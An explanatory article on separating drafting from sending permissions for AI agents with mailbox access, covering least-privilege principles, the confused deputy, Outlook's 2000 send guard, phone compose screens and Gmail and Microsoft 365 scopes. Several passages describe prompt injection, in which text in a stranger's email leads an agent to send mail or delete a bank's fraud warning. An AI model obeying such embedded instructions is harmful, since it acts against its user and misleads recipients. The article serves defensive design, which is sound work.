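# Drafting versus sending: least privilege for AI agents with email access

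## What drafting and sending permissions are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, often over many steps. When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, they can grant its permissions separately. Draft permission lets the agent create or edit unsent messages, while send permission lets it deliver messages to their recipients. An agent with only draft permission can write any number of messages, but they stay in the drafts folder until a person sends them. The usual argument for granting only draft permission is least privilege, a rule from 1970s computer security that a program should have only the authority its task needs.

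A user might want an assistant to summarise each morning's mail, draft replies to messages that need one, and send attendees a reminder before each meeting. One app often does all three, though the tasks need quite different permissions.

| Task | Read mail | Draft | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's mail | yes | no | no |
| Draft replies for the user to check | yes | yes | no |
| Send meeting reminders | no, if it can see the calendar | no | yes, to attendees |

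The reminder task doesn't need draft permission because an agent can pass finished text directly to a function that sends it. It is the only task here that needs send permission, and only to send a predictable message to people already on the invitation.

### What changes when a message goes out

The user can correct, delete or ignore a draft, and normally nobody else sees it. Once the message is sent, a copy sits on a server the sender doesn't control, and recipients may assume the sender meant what it says and act on it before anyone notices a mistake.

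Recovering a sent email is mostly a matter of luck. "Undo send" buttons generally work by holding a message for a few seconds before it leaves. After that, LegalVision's *What Are Your Reporting Obligations if You Send an Email*, a guide for businesses in England, recommends attempting a recall immediately or asking the recipient to delete the message unread. Both remedies depend on someone else's mail system or goodwill. If the email contains personal data and puts people's rights at risk, the business has 72 hours to report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

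Misdirected email was the most common type of incident that organisations reported to the ICO in October to December 2024, at 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, gives 4,604 incidents for July to September 2026, a quarterly record. Of these, 1,371 were cyber incidents and the other 3,233 were in the category that includes misdirected email. Martin gives no separate count for misdirected emails. If they still made up 21% of all incidents, there would have been just under a thousand, but that share may well have changed.

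Australian figures are similar, and the scheme there covers only breaches likely to cause serious harm. The country's regulator, OAIC, counted 71 notifications of personal information emailed to the wrong recipient in the second half of 2024, or 42% of all breaches from human error (*Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024*). Kind's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025* reports 532 notifications for the next six months, 193 of them from human error. *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*, a summary by the law firm Sparke Helmore, attributes 44% of the human-error breaches to wrong-recipient email, which is about 85 notifications, or 16% of the total. In Guernsey, a much smaller jurisdiction, misaddressed email was again the most common type among 61 breaches in the last quarter of 2025, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting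 by employees in final quarter of 2025*.

These figures show that sending email to the wrong address causes a lot of harm without any attacker being involved, though they don't measure how often AI agents make this mistake. Requiring a human to press Send prevents an agent from sending alone, but it doesn't ensure that the address is right. Osterman Research blames misaddressed email on type-ahead addressing and the pace of office work, and the person who checks an agent's draft works at the same pace.

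### Least privilege and four related principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection into shared computers. One of its examples divides authority by type of action, much as an email permission does. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might keep the list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

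"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines least privilege as the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs could have been responsible. For example, if only an agent's reminder task can send email, a strange message in the sent folder probably came from that task.

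Four of the other principles matter for email agents:

- Fail-safe defaults: access is off unless a rule turns it on. If the designer forgets something, the result is a refusal, which somebody notices quickly. With a list of forbidden actions, a forgotten entry leaves access open, and normal use may never reveal it.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check. An "always allow" button on an approval prompt is a design of this kind.
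- Separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. Where an agent can only draft and a person must send, a bad message needs a failure by both.
- Psychological acceptability: the mechanism should be easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit, and it should match their own picture of what they are protecting. A user who thinks "it can only write drafts" will make mistakes if the consent screen divides things up some other way.

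These principles conflict in practice. Checking every action provides good mediation but can make a system miserable to use, and Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, expect people to reject or switch off mechanisms that are too burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may be fine.

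### Measuring excess authority

Excess authority is the set of permissions a user grants an agent beyond those its task needs. If *G* is the set of permissions the agent holds and *N* is the set its task needs, the excess is the set difference *G* \ *N*.

Suppose the user in the example grants one app everything at once, so *G* = {read, draft, send}. Then the excess for each task is:

- summaries, *N* = {read}: excess {draft, send}
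- replies, *N* = {read, draft}: excess {send}
- reminders, *N* = {send}: excess {read, draft}

But if *N* covers all three tasks together, it equals *G*, so the excess is empty and the app formally satisfies least privilege.

Working out the agent's permissions for each task seems more useful than working them out for all its tasks combined. An unused send permission is most dangerous while the agent is reading text from strangers, as it does when it summarises the morning's mail. The combined calculation leaves out this risk because it counts a permission needed on Thursday afternoon as needed all week.

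The result also depends on how finely one describes the permissions. If a meeting has six attendees, the reminder task needs to send to only six addresses, but an ordinary send permission covers every address in the world. The task has no excess sending authority if we count named permissions, since it needs the send permission, but nearly all of its sending authority is excess if we count addresses.

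As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a framework in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a new, short-lived agent for each task. The short-lived agent gets only the data it needs for that task. The system discards the agent afterwards, so a malicious instruction that reaches it can't affect later tasks.

This works best when somebody knows the tasks in advance, and often nobody does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions once and the user can see them at installation. An agent's needs become clear only when it gets a request in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should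 be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. Starting again with a cleared context is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. The same problem arises with email, where "Sort out Thursday's meeting" could mean a draft, a reminder or a cancellation to twelve people, and *N* is different for each.

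### Tokens, scopes, tools and prompt injection

An access token is a string of characters that a mail service issues to an application after the user signs in and consents. The application attaches the token to each request, so the application never needs the user's password. A scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as permission to read mail. The mail service refuses any request that the token's scopes don't cover. Each provider defines its own scopes, and Gmail and Microsoft 365 divide permissions between them differently.

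*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and the user's delegation allow it. A valid token can identify the user's assistant to a mail service, but it doesn't establish whether the user wanted this particular email sent to this particular person.

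The model produces text, and a host application (the program that runs the model, such as a chat app) carries out any action in the mailbox. The host gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, with names like create_draft or send_message. To use one, the model writes a structured call with the tool's name and arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step.

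The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A mail provider can run an MCP server that offers email tools, and any compatible host can use them without custom code. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

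Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for help with a trip to Paris, the agent queries a flight-search service, and the service's response contains an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to an attacker. A mailbox is especially easy to target because anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

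A model can't simply ignore instructions in everything it reads, because users often want an agent to act on what it finds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one GitLab issue, discovers that it depends on another, and summarises both. An attack uses the same mechanism, but here it is helpful. For them, this case differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

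### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced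 the billing records.

The user had no authority over the billing file, and the compiler did not need to access it. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence for an unrelated purpose.

An email agent closely fits this pattern, with the user's token corresponding to the licence in the Tymshare case. A stranger's email supplies a recipient and some text, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the agent sends the message with the mailbox owner's authority. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, and argue that it should be fixed in the authorization system as well as in the model.

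Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there. The compiler could instead refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no rights over the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

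Something similar is possible for the meeting reminders. The sending tool could accept a calendar entry in place of an email address and look up the attendees itself. An address in the body of a stranger's email could then never become a recipient. (The stranger might still get onto the calendar by sending an invitation, so this isn't airtight.)

The analogy is limited because Hardy's programmers knew which authority each write should use and lacked only a way to express it. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and may not separate them reliably. So software outside the model has to keep a dependable record of whose authority applies.

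### Where a "no sending" limit can stand

Suppose the model in the example, for whatever reason, produces a call to send_message. The host application checks whether that tool is on its list. If it is, the host may pause for approval, meaning a person's consent to one specific action before it happens. If the person agrees, the host attaches the access token and passes the request to the mail service, which checks the token's scope. A "no sending" limit can stand at any of these points: the list of tools, the approval step or the scope. (OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, names matching causes of trouble: excessive functionality, autonomy and permissions.)

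Telling the model never to send is a much weaker measure. Christodorescu and colleagues note that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model receives, and an instruction in the prompt has the same weakness. In their example, a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker would also learn from the failures. The instruction is still worth including because it will prevent some mistakes that don't involve an attacker.

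The token's scope is the most reliable place to block sending. If the scope doesn't cover sending, the mail service refuses any request to send, even if an email has misled the model. An attacker who takes over the host application and steals the token can still read mail and fill the drafts folder, but can't send anything with that token. This protection works only if the provider offers a scope that allows drafting but not sending, the host holds no broader token, and nobody persuades the user to consent to one later.

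Leaving send_message off the tool list works well against a misbehaving model, because the host has no such function to run even if the model writes out the call. The other tools still need checking, since one of them could also send mail, such as a browser already signed in to the user's webmail. The list doesn't protect against a compromised host that holds a token covering sending, because the attacker can contact the mail service directly. It is safer for a separate MCP server to hold the token and offer no sending tool. An attacker who controls the host can then call only the tools the server offers, so the server becomes the component to defend.

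Approval is the most flexible of these limits, since it can stop a bad message and let a good one through. It protects against a misbehaving model if the host itself displays the true recipient and full text, and the person reads them. The person may not read them, and a compromised host can undermine both conditions by skipping the question or by showing one message and sending another. Approval then works only if the mail service itself asks the user, through a channel the host can't alter. In an unattended run, where nobody is present to approve the agent's actions, the message has to wait.

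The user in the example could sensibly run the summaries and draft replies on a token that can't send email, and give the reminders a separate token and a tool that accepts only calendar entries. The agent that reads strangers' email then has no permission to send any, though it may still have other ways to send data out, such as a tool that fetches web pages.

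## Outlook in 2000: asking before a program sends mail

Software was sending email in people's names without their knowledge long before AI agents existed. The best-known cases involved Outlook, Microsoft's desktop mail program. Outlook has an object model, a set of functions that let other programs control it. In the 1990s, a database could use these functions to email a report, or a synchronisation tool could use them to copy contacts to a handheld device. Outlook didn't ask the user first, and malicious programs could use the same functions.

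### How Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread

Melissa was a macro, a small program stored inside a Word document. CERT/CC (1999), a computer security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that when someone opened an infected attachment with macros enabled, Melissa changed Word's settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then used Outlook to email the document to the first 50 entries in every address book the victim could read. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list got a copy. Finally, it infected the template that Word uses for new documents, so it could later send out the victim's own files, including confidential ones.

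Each message had the subject "Important Message From" followed by the victim's name, so it looked like ordinary mail from a colleague. As far as CERT/CC knew, Melissa exploited no new vulnerability.

The first confirmed reports of Melissa came on Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to a later FAQ from CERT/CC (1999), and one site had received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. On Macs the macro could infect documents but couldn't send email, and CERT/CC expected it to spread more slowly there. Melissa's author, David Smith, acknowledged more than $80 million in damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

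The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 was a script that arrived as an email attachment and used Outlook to mail itself to every entry in the victim's address books. It also overwrote files and spread through chat programs and shared folders, so email did not cause all of the damage. By 8 May, four days after issuing its first advisory on the worm, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the worm had affected most federal agencies.

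### What the object model guard did

Microsoft (2000) announced the Outlook E-mail Security Update on 15 May, and called limiting popular features of its own product an "unprecedented step". The update came out on 7 June, after a three-week delay, according to Computerworld's *Outlook patch ships* (2000). It blocked attachments of types that can contain programs, restricted scripts in messages, and added the "object model guard", which interrupted other programs when they tried to send mail or read addresses. Because these changes arrived together, it is hard to know how much the guard alone contributed.

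The rules below come from *OL2000*, a Microsoft article for developers, and *Avoiding Excessive Security Warnings when Sending Automated E-mail Messages* (Wong, 2004).

| What a program tried to do | Outlook's response |
|---|---|
| Send a message | Ask the user every time |
| Read addresses in contacts or messages | Ask the user, who could allow access for up to ten minutes |
| Save a message as a file outside Outlook | Ask the user, since a program could extract addresses from the file |
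| Press the toolbar's Send button through the object model | Refuse |
| Fill in a recipient's address | Allow |
| Save a message in the mailbox | Allow |
| Open a finished message for the user to send | Allow |

So a program that already knew the address could prepare a message without interruption, much like an agent with draft permission. The guard applied even to programs with a valid digital signature.

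When a program tried to send mail, the user saw a box that began "A program is trying to automatically send e-mail on your behalf." According to Microsoft, the box asked whether to allow this and advised choosing No if the request was unexpected, because it might be a virus. The wording didn't identify the program, the recipient or the contents of the message.

The No button worked immediately, but the Yes button was disabled for the first five seconds. Wong says the delay was meant to discourage people from agreeing without thinking. It also slowed bulk sending, because each Yes covered only one message. ILOVEYOU mailed its copies one at a time, so on a computer with 50 contacts it would have needed permission to read the address book, then 50 separate approvals over at least 250 seconds. Few people would probably have approved all 50. The guard was weaker against Melissa, which addressed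 a single message to as many as 50 people. Once Melissa could read the addresses, one mistaken Yes per address book would have let it send that message.

Permission to read addresses was looser than permission to send. Gregg (2006), in *Code Security Changes in Outlook 2007*, explains that a timed approval covered every program that used the object model, including programs that hadn't asked. A user who allowed ten minutes of access so a phone could synchronise also let any worm on the computer read the contacts during that time. The worm would still have needed approval for each message it sent.

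### Broken programs and automatic clicking

The guard treated a company's newsletter the same way as a worm. Microsoft's *Description of known issues with the Outlook E-mail Security Update* gives the example of a mail merge, in which Word writes a personalised email to each person on a list. A merge to 100 people took over eight minutes, and the user had to approve each message. Slipstick Systems, a site for Outlook specialists, considered mail merge essentially unusable. Some companies' "digital dashboards", web pages that displayed Outlook data, stopped working if the user clicked No, because their developers hadn't planned for a refusal.

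The update also affected disabled users. Microsoft (2001) acknowledged that the update blocked the standard accessibility command for pressing Send, which voice input tools, on-screen keyboards and switch devices relied on. Microsoft recommended that these tools instead use keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+Enter, which still worked. Presumably a malicious program could also have opened a finished message and sent it with the same shortcut.

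Slepner (2000) reported in *Outlook Security Update Now Available* that the released version let administrators customise the warnings. In companies that ran Microsoft's Exchange mail server, they could approve all sending automatically, though Wong warned that malicious programs would benefit too.

Other users installed software to answer the warnings for them. ContextMagic advertises a free utility, *Express ClickYes*, that runs in the background and clicks Yes. Users can't choose which programs it approves, so while it is on, it will approve a worm's messages along with the newsletter. A paid version lets users list the programs they want to allow. Microsoft had anticipated part of this problem and stopped a common scripting command from dismissing the warnings, but third-party tools used other methods. Wong strongly discouraged such tools.

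Wong also worried that people would get used to clicking Yes themselves and miss a real threat. She gave no figures, but researchers have since measured approval habits among people who use AI agents.

Developers could avoid the warning by sending mail without going through Outlook. Cornell (2002), in *Microsoft Outlook 2002 Developer Security Overview*, suggested doing this with CDOSYS, a library that came with Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Virus writers could use CDOSYS to avoid the warning too, because the guard was in Outlook, on the user's computer, and could check only programs that used Outlook's interfaces. A check on the mail server would have covered messages from the user's account whether or not they went through Outlook.

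### Later versions of Outlook

Outlook 2002 included the guard from the start. Starting with Outlook 2003, add-ins (programs that run inside Outlook) could by default send mail without a warning.

Outlook 2007 made a much larger change. Gregg explains that by default, Outlook turned the warnings off for all programs if Windows reported working, up-to-date antivirus software. If the antivirus software lapsed, the warnings came back immediately. An administrator on the computer could instead set the warnings to appear always or never, though Microsoft recommended against "never". The aim was to protect users "without overwhelming the user with excessive warning messages".

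Outlook still shows the warning. Microsoft's *A program is trying to send an e-mail message on your behalf* covers versions from Outlook 2013 to Outlook 2021 and Microsoft 365, and attributes the warning to inactive or out-of-date antivirus software.

Dropping the warning on computers with up-to-date antivirus software was probably reasonable for most users, since people learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always about legitimate software. But it replaced a decision about each message with a check on whether the computer was likely to be infected. If the antivirus software was up to date, any program that reached Outlook through the object model could send anything to anyone.

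### Compose screens on phones

Phone systems avoided most of these warnings by making the user's own Send button part of the normal route. On an iPhone, an app that wants to send an email from the user's account can ask the system for a standard compose screen. Apple's *MFMailComposeViewController*, the documentation for this feature, describes the steps:

1. The app fills in the recipients, subject, text and attachments.
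2. The system displays the message. From then on, the user can edit it but the app can't, and the system ignores any attempt by the app to change it.
3. The user sends the message or cancels it. If they send it, it goes to the outbox of Apple's Mail app, which delivers it.

The app can detect which button the user pressed, but it has no function for sending the message itself. It also can't rearrange the screen, for instance to hide the recipients.

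Android does something similar by having one app hand the message to another. Android Developers' *Common intents* explains that an app describes the action it wants in an object called an intent, and the system finds an app that can carry it out. If several can, the user picks one. Darcey and Conder, in *Quick Tip*, a tutorial on sending email this way, note that the first app needs no messaging permission because it never sends anything. The user decides in the mail app whether to send the message.

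In 2000, Outlook already let a program open a finished message in a compose screen for the user without triggering a warning. But many Outlook programs were meant to send mail automatically, and opening each message this way would not have helped someone with 100 newsletters to send.

Android allows some actions without a button press. For example, an app with permission to set alarms can tell the clock app to skip its confirmation screen. This seems fine because the user can delete an alarm and it normally bothers nobody else.

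### User-driven access control

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues set out a general version of this idea in their 2012 paper *User-Driven Access Control*, a few years after Apple introduced its compose screen. They wanted users to be able to give apps access to things like the camera without disruptive questions, so they proposed treating an action the user would take anyway as permission.

Microsoft's *User-driven access control*, a patent on the same idea, describes an app whose screen includes a "gadget", a control associated with a particular resource. The system treats the user's interaction with the gadget as permission to use that resource. For example, a chat app could contain a camera button that the operating system controls. When the user presses it, the system takes a photo and gives it to the app. The system doesn't need to show a separate warning, because someone who presses a camera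 button wants a photo, and the app doesn't need permission to use the camera at other times.

Android's contact picker works on this principle. When the user picks a contact for an app, the app gets temporary permission to read that contact, even if it has no general permission to read contacts. Outlook's address warning interrupted the user, and approving it could open the whole address book for up to ten minutes. The picker requires no extra step and reveals much less, so it does better on both least privilege and psychological acceptability.

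The method depends on whether the system can tell that a person pressed the button and whether that person understands what the button does. Outlook had trouble with the first condition because a voice input tool pressing Send for its user looked much like a virus pressing Send.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

Outlook's warning essentially asked whether the user expected a program to send mail. This was a good question for catching a worm, because the victim didn't expect one to. It is much less useful for an agent, because a user who has asked an agent to handle their mail expects it to send some. The agent's mistakes are more likely to be in the recipient or the text, which Outlook's warning didn't show. A compose screen shows both, so it is a better model for approving an agent's messages.

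Apple's rule that the app can't change a message once it is on screen is also worth copying. An agent with draft permission can usually edit its drafts, so it could change one after the user has checked it, perhaps because a new email has misled it. A mail program could prevent this by locking a draft when the user opens it.

User-driven access control only partly fits email written by an agent. Someone who presses a camera button knows nearly everything about what they are permitting, and so does someone who sends an email they have just typed. A user who sends an agent's draft, however, knows only what they have read of it. Pressing Send is good evidence that they wanted to reply, but weaker evidence that they wanted to quote the price in the third paragraph. They have to read the draft to know what they are approving, and that uses up some of the time the agent saved.

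The button also stops being evidence of consent if the agent can press it. Some agents control the mouse and keyboard, and a compose screen offers little protection against them unless the system can tell their clicks from a person's.

The antivirus check in Outlook 2007 is a poor model for agents. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, but an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a legitimate program using its authority for the wrong person, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Trusting add-ins by default has the same weakness.

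None of these designs helps much when the user is absent. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that an app may not need to ask separately for permissions it mostly uses in response to the user, but that background use should have its own authorisation. The meeting reminders from the earlier example are background use, since nobody will be there to press Send. However, the user chose the attendees when creating the invitation, and a sending tool that accepts only calendar entries in effect treats that choice as permission. Limiting the tool to one reminder per attendee, with fixed text, would greatly restrict how a misled agent could misuse it.

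## Gmail and Microsoft 365: how each divides drafting from sending

A developer can give an agent a token that allows drafting but not sending only if the mail provider offers a scope that separates the two. Microsoft 365 offers one. Gmail's long-standing scopes don't separate them, because the ones that let an app create a draft also let it send that draft. In late 2026 Google began to list new scopes for drafts, which may change this.

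### The scopes side by side

Apps reach a Gmail mailbox through the Gmail API and a Microsoft 365 mailbox through Microsoft Graph. Both are sets of functions that programs call over the internet, and each function accepts only tokens with certain scopes, which Microsoft calls "permissions". The table below draws on the lists that Google and Microsoft publish for developers, and on the plainer descriptions in Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

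| Scope | Read | Draft | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gmail** | | | | |
| gmail.metadata | labels and headers only | no | no | no |
| gmail.readonly | all mail | no | no | no |
| gmail.insert | no | adds messages to the mailbox | no | no |
| gmail.send | no | no | yes | no |
| gmail.compose | drafts only | yes | yes | drafts only |
| gmail.modify | all mail | yes | yes | yes, but only by way of Trash |
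| mail.google.com | all mail | yes | yes | yes, permanently |
| **Microsoft 365** | | | | |
| Mail.ReadBasic | all but the text and attachments | no | no | no |
| Mail.Read | all mail | no | no | no |
| Mail.ReadWrite | all mail | yes | no | yes |
| Mail.Send | no | no | yes | no |

The rows that matter most for a drafting agent are gmail.compose and Mail.ReadWrite. Google describes gmail.compose as "Manage drafts and send emails". Microsoft's description of Mail.ReadWrite ends with "Does not include permission to send mail", so an app that also sends mail must request Mail.Send.

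Both providers have separate scopes for mailbox settings, some of which can make mail leave the account without any send permission.

An agent that connects to Gmail through IMAP or SMTP, the older protocols that desktop mail programs use, must use the mail.google.com scope because no other scope works with them. Its token lets it send mail and read or permanently delete anything in the mailbox, even if it only summarises the morning's mail. Google tells developers to switch to the Gmail API unless their app needs to delete mail permanently.

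### Why gmail.compose is not a drafts-only scope

The gmail.compose scope allows an app to send email as well as draft it, though its name suggests only drafting and some guides describe it that way. Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, a table from a company that sells software integrations, describes the scope as "Create and open email drafts" and lists gmail.send separately for sending. A developer who relied on that table might give an agent gmail.compose and wrongly promise users that it can't send anything.

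A Gmail token that allows an agent to create drafts also allows it to send them. The function drafts.create creates a draft, and drafts.send delivers an existing draft to the addresses in its To, Cc and Bcc fields. According to Google's *Method* pages for the two functions, each accepts a token with any one of the same three scopes: mail.google.com, gmail.modify or gmail.compose.

The gmail.send scope doesn't authorize drafts.send, so an app that holds only gmail.send can send a new message but can't send a draft already in the mailbox. This complicates a design in which the agent writes drafts and a separate approval program with only gmail.send sends the ones the user accepts. The approval program would also need gmail.compose, or would have to get the text from somewhere else and send it as a new message.

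Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that an app can send a Gmail draft as it stands or supply a new version in the same request. When an app updates a draft, Gmail destroys the message inside it and puts the new one in its place. So if an approval program records only which draft the user accepted, the text sent may differ from what the user read. It would be safer to keep a copy of what the user saw and send exactly that.

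### Drafting replies on each system

Take the reply-drafting task from the earlier example, for which *N* = {read, draft}.

On Gmail, gmail.readonly plus gmail.compose is the closest fit among the older scopes for an agent that only reads mail and writes drafts. These scopes don't let the agent alter or delete messages the user has received, but they do let it delete drafts and send mail to anyone. The application therefore has to limit sending, either through the list of tools it gives the agent or in some other way.

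Google's own MCP server for Gmail at first had no tool for sending mail. In June 2026, Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten tools for the server, including create_draft. But according to Google's documentation in September, create_draft still required one of the three scopes that drafts.send accepts. An attacker who took over the host and its token could therefore have sent mail anyway.

A limit in the tool list can also disappear when somebody adds a tool. By late November the server offered send_message, reply and forward, according to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, though it asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending. A token with the gmail.compose scope already allowed sending through the Gmail API, so the scope did not prevent it either. Developers who want an agent only to draft should have the host allow only listed tools, and keep new tools off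 the list until someone has checked them. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

On Microsoft 365, an agent needs only the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create drafts. If the model or the host tries to send an email, Microsoft's servers reject the request. But the permission also allows the agent to change received mail and delete any mail, which is much more access than it needs to add drafts. For example, a malicious email could cause the agent to delete a fraud warning from the user's bank, and the user might never know the warning had arrived.

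In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a developer posting as poiuytrez (2021) told Microsoft that Mail.ReadWrite was "way too large" for an app that just creates messages in a mailbox, and asked for a narrower permission called Mail.Write. The request is still marked "New" and has no comments, and Microsoft's list of permissions does not include Mail.Write. The narrower permission would be most useful to an app that gets its text from outside the mailbox. An agent that drafts replies would also need Mail.Read to see the messages it was answering, but the two permissions together could still exclude deletion if Microsoft designed Mail.Write that way.

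poiuytrez pointed to Gmail's gmail.insert scope as a model. It lets an app add messages to a mailbox without reading or sending any. According to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, apps have been able to label an inserted message as a draft since March 2015. This might let an app draft without send permission even under Gmail's older scopes, though a developer would have to test whether Gmail treats the result as an ordinary draft. The new risk is that an app with this scope could probably add a message that appears to come from the user's boss, since the insert and import functions help people move old mail between accounts.

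Microsoft's division is better if the main worry is a bad message going out. Deleted mail is a serious loss, but it mostly harms the user, who may have a backup, while a sent email affects other people and is hard to take back. On either system, a separate server that holds the token and offers only reading and drafting tools limits the agent's use of permissions it doesn't need. If that server fails, an attacker can wreck the mailbox on Microsoft 365 or email everyone the user knows on Gmail.

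### What Google's review tiers measure

Google reviews apps before they can freely ask the public for access to Gmail, and it sorts scopes into three tiers that determine how strict the review is:

- Non-sensitive scopes need only basic verification. The scope for managing labels is one of these.
- Sensitive scopes give access to specific user data and need additional verification. This tier includes gmail.send.
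- Restricted scopes give wide access to user data and have the strictest verification. An app that stores this data on servers, or transmits it, must also go through a security assessment.

Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists eight Gmail scopes in the top tier. They include gmail.compose but not gmail.send, so an app that can only send gets a lighter review than one that can draft and send. An agent that uses gmail.compose and runs its model in the cloud will normally need the security assessment too, because it has to pass drafts to a server.

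Creating a draft in Gmail requires a restricted scope that sending doesn't, which looks backwards to anyone worried about what an agent might send. *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a discussion among users of the task automation service Pipedream, records one developer's surprise at this. A user had asked for a version of the Gmail "send email" action that would leave the message in the drafts folder. The reply was that Pipedream's main Gmail app couldn't do this because it had permission to send but not the scope for creating drafts.

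Under Google's definitions, the tiers mainly reflect how much of the user's data an app can access. An app with gmail.send can't read anything in the mailbox, so a breach at the company that runs the app wouldn't expose the user's stored mail. An app with gmail.compose can read every draft, including those the user decided not to send. The tiers don't rank apps by the harm they could do to other people by sending messages in the user's name. Read access doesn't fully explain the tiers either, since gmail.insert is restricted even though it can't read any mail.

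The effect on developers is unfortunate. A cautious developer who wants a person to check each message faces a more expensive review than one whose app sends everything immediately. Google even recommends gmail.send to developers who ask for gmail.compose but don't need to manage drafts in Gmail. That is good advice for an app that sends invitations, and it protects the user's drafts. For an agent, it could remove the stage at which a person would have caught a mistake. (Google's guidance then recommends gmail.compose for apps that only send and don't manage drafts, which contradicts its previous sentence and is probably a slip.)

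Google's review limits some excess authority. Google rejects requests for scopes that an app would need only for future features, so a tool that summarises mail can't get send permission now for a sending feature its developer might add later. Reviewers can't do much about the sending authority that gmail.compose includes, because an app that manages drafts has a good reason to request that scope. People who set up an agent for their own account can also use Google's personal mode, which doesn't require verification.

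One scope in the lightest tier allows both drafting and sending. It is for Gmail add-ons, small apps that run inside Gmail, and it lets them manage drafts and send emails only when the user interacts with the add-on. This resembles the user-driven access control that Roesner and colleagues proposed. The restriction prevents an add-on from sending mail while the user is away, but a click inside the add-on isn't necessarily approval of a message. The user might have clicked to ask for a summary.

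### Apps that send but can't read

The meeting reminders in the earlier example need the opposite division, with permission to send but no access to the user's mail. Both providers support this. On Gmail, the gmail.send scope lets an app send messages but not read or change the mailbox. On Microsoft 365, the sendMail function sends a finished message in one step and requires only the Mail.Send permission. By default, it also saves a copy in the user's Sent Items folder, even if the app has no other access to the mailbox. The copy gives the user a record of what the agent sent, but the app can choose not to save it.

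A send-only agent can't read the mailbox, so it can't pick up malicious instructions from incoming mail or leak old messages. It could still send nonsense or spam to any address, and it can't check whether an attendee has already replied to decline.

Intermediaries can undo this division. Nylas sells a single interface for connecting apps to several mail providers. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, Dishant described giving Mail.Send to a Nylas app that only needed to send. Every attempt failed with a missing-scope error until Dishant added Mail.ReadWrite. A support engineer confirmed that this was because Nylas creates a draft first and then sends it.

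A follow-up post in the same discussion asked Nylas to use sendMail for customers who had granted only Mail.Send, since many large companies can't approve Mail.ReadWrite for an app that only sends. Nylas declined. Sending directly doesn't return the message identifier that Nylas uses to match replies and track opens and link clicks. Large attachments also require a draft first.

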